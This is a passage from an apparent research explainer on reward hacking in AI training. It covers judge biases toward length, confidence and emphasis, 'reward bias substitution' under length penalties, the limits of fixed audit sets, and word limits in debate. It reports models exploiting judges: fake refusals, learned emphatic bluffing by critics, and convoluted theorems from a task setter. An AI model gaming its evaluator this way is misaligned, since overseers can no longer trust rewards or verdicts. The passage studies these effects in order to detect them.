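Changes in the judge's writing are another signal that is easy to track. In the judge-only training of Kenton and colleagues, the judge's evaluations became much shorter as it lost reliability. But with the weakened judge, evaluations became shorter in every version of the game, even the one with a rebuttal, where the judge stayed most reliable. A change like this is therefore a reason to read some transcripts, which is how Liu and colleagues discovered the fake refusals.

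### When a penalty moves the problem elsewhere

The main objection to constraints such as word limits is that discouraging one way of exploiting the judge may encourage another. A judge that favours length may also favour confidence, flattery or formatting. If a penalty stops length from raising the player's reward, training can push the player towards whichever of the others still does. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives this effect its name and demonstrates it in single-player training.

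Researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a reward model, subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token in the answer. They ran four random seeds at each of three penalty strengths, one of which was zero.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
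| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change, nor did a measure of sycophancy. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. A developer who tracked only length and MMLU would have judged the penalty a success.

Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is plausible. Expressions of doubt add words, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so cutting the doubts shortens an answer and raises its reward. It is less certain that this explains the fall in accuracy. A model pushed to be brief may also leave out reasoning it needs, which would hurt its answers even if the reward model didn't favor confidence. The experiment covers one small model and one reward model, and doesn't separate these effects.

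Developers often test a correction to a reward model on a fixed audit set, a collection of existing answers with known quality. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can reliably tell a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The set shows how the corrected reward ranks existing answers, but not which answers a model will write once it trains on that reward. Those depend on how the model tended to answer before this training.

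Their proof uses a simple model in which each answer has a length, a confidence and a quality. The original reward is the sum of the three, and the correction removes length. If the KL penalty has strength β, and each feature has a variance of 1 in the starting model's answers, the correction changes the trained model's averages by

change in confidence = −(correlation of length with confidence) / β

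change in quality = −(correlation of length with quality) / β

The correlations are those in the starting model's answers, so the same correction can affect two starting models differently, even with β = 1 for both. In the first model, length has no correlation with confidence and a correlation of −0.5 with quality, because its long answers ramble. The correction raises quality by 0.5 and doesn't change confidence. In the second, long answers are more hesitant but better, so length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence and 0.5 with quality. The correction raises confidence by 0.5 and lowers quality by 0.5. Every audit score is the same in both cases because the audit set and both rewards are the same.

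If the audit answers come from the starting model and β is known, however, a developer can reweight them to estimate what training will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes, and exploits are often answers of this kind.

Liu and colleagues' small judges show the same problem. On a fixed test set, a 4-billion-parameter judge that had learned from the large judge's reasoning scored 85.9 out of 100 for agreement with the large judge. A judge of the same size that had not learned from that reasoning scored 85.1. Despite the similar scores, only training with the first judge produced models that could fool the large judge.

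Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on the answers a model writes after optimisation, for which a short training run or best-of-N selection is enough. Developers should measure correctness along with length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families. They should also report how much the correction changes the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward leaves the rankings unchanged but halves the relative weight of the KL penalty.

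None of the 30 published corrections surveyed came with all the evidence needed to rule out substitution. Passing these checks would rule out substitution only for the features measured, because the pressure could still move to a feature that nobody tracked.

### How far the objection applies to two players

Lamparth and colleagues penalised the answer that users would read. In debate training, the word limit applies to the critique, so an overconfident critic doesn't harm users directly. It can still harm them indirectly if its confidence persuades the judge to reject correct solutions, because those verdicts train the generator.

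An opponent may also limit the damage from a new exploit. A generator that is allowed a rebuttal can point out a false claim, and a judge that works through the mathematics can dismiss it. A single model trained against a reward model faces neither obstacle. But these protections work only if the opponent can answer the exploit or the judge can check it, and they help little when the judge simply favors emphatic text.

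The proof doesn't carry over directly to a two-player game, because it assumes the reward stays fixed while one model learns, and in a game each side's reward also depends on what the other has learned. The practical lesson probably applies even more strongly, because both the solutions and the critiques have changed since an old set of debates was collected.

There is little evidence of substitution in debate. Kenton and colleagues saw bold text and emphatic language at 150 words, but their critic became more aggressive with the higher word limit. If it were using emphasis to make up for lost length, it should have been more aggressive with the tighter limit. The critic that Wells and colleagues trained also used harsh, emotive language, without a tight word limit. These critics may have learned emphasis because it worked on the judge, and perhaps would have done so whatever the limit.

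When Bailey and colleagues stopped rewarding their task setter for impossible theorems, it turned to long, convoluted theorems. They noticed this by reading the theorems and comparing their form with that of the target theorems.

For debate, a developer could test word limits directly by training critics under several limits and under none, then counting emphatic phrases, false quotations and unfounded objections per 100 words. The developer would also need to measure how often the judge accepts wrong solutions and rejects correct ones, using labelled solutions from each run. If tighter limits led to more of these bluffs per word, and the judge rejected more correct solutions as a result, shorter critiques would be no safer than long ones.
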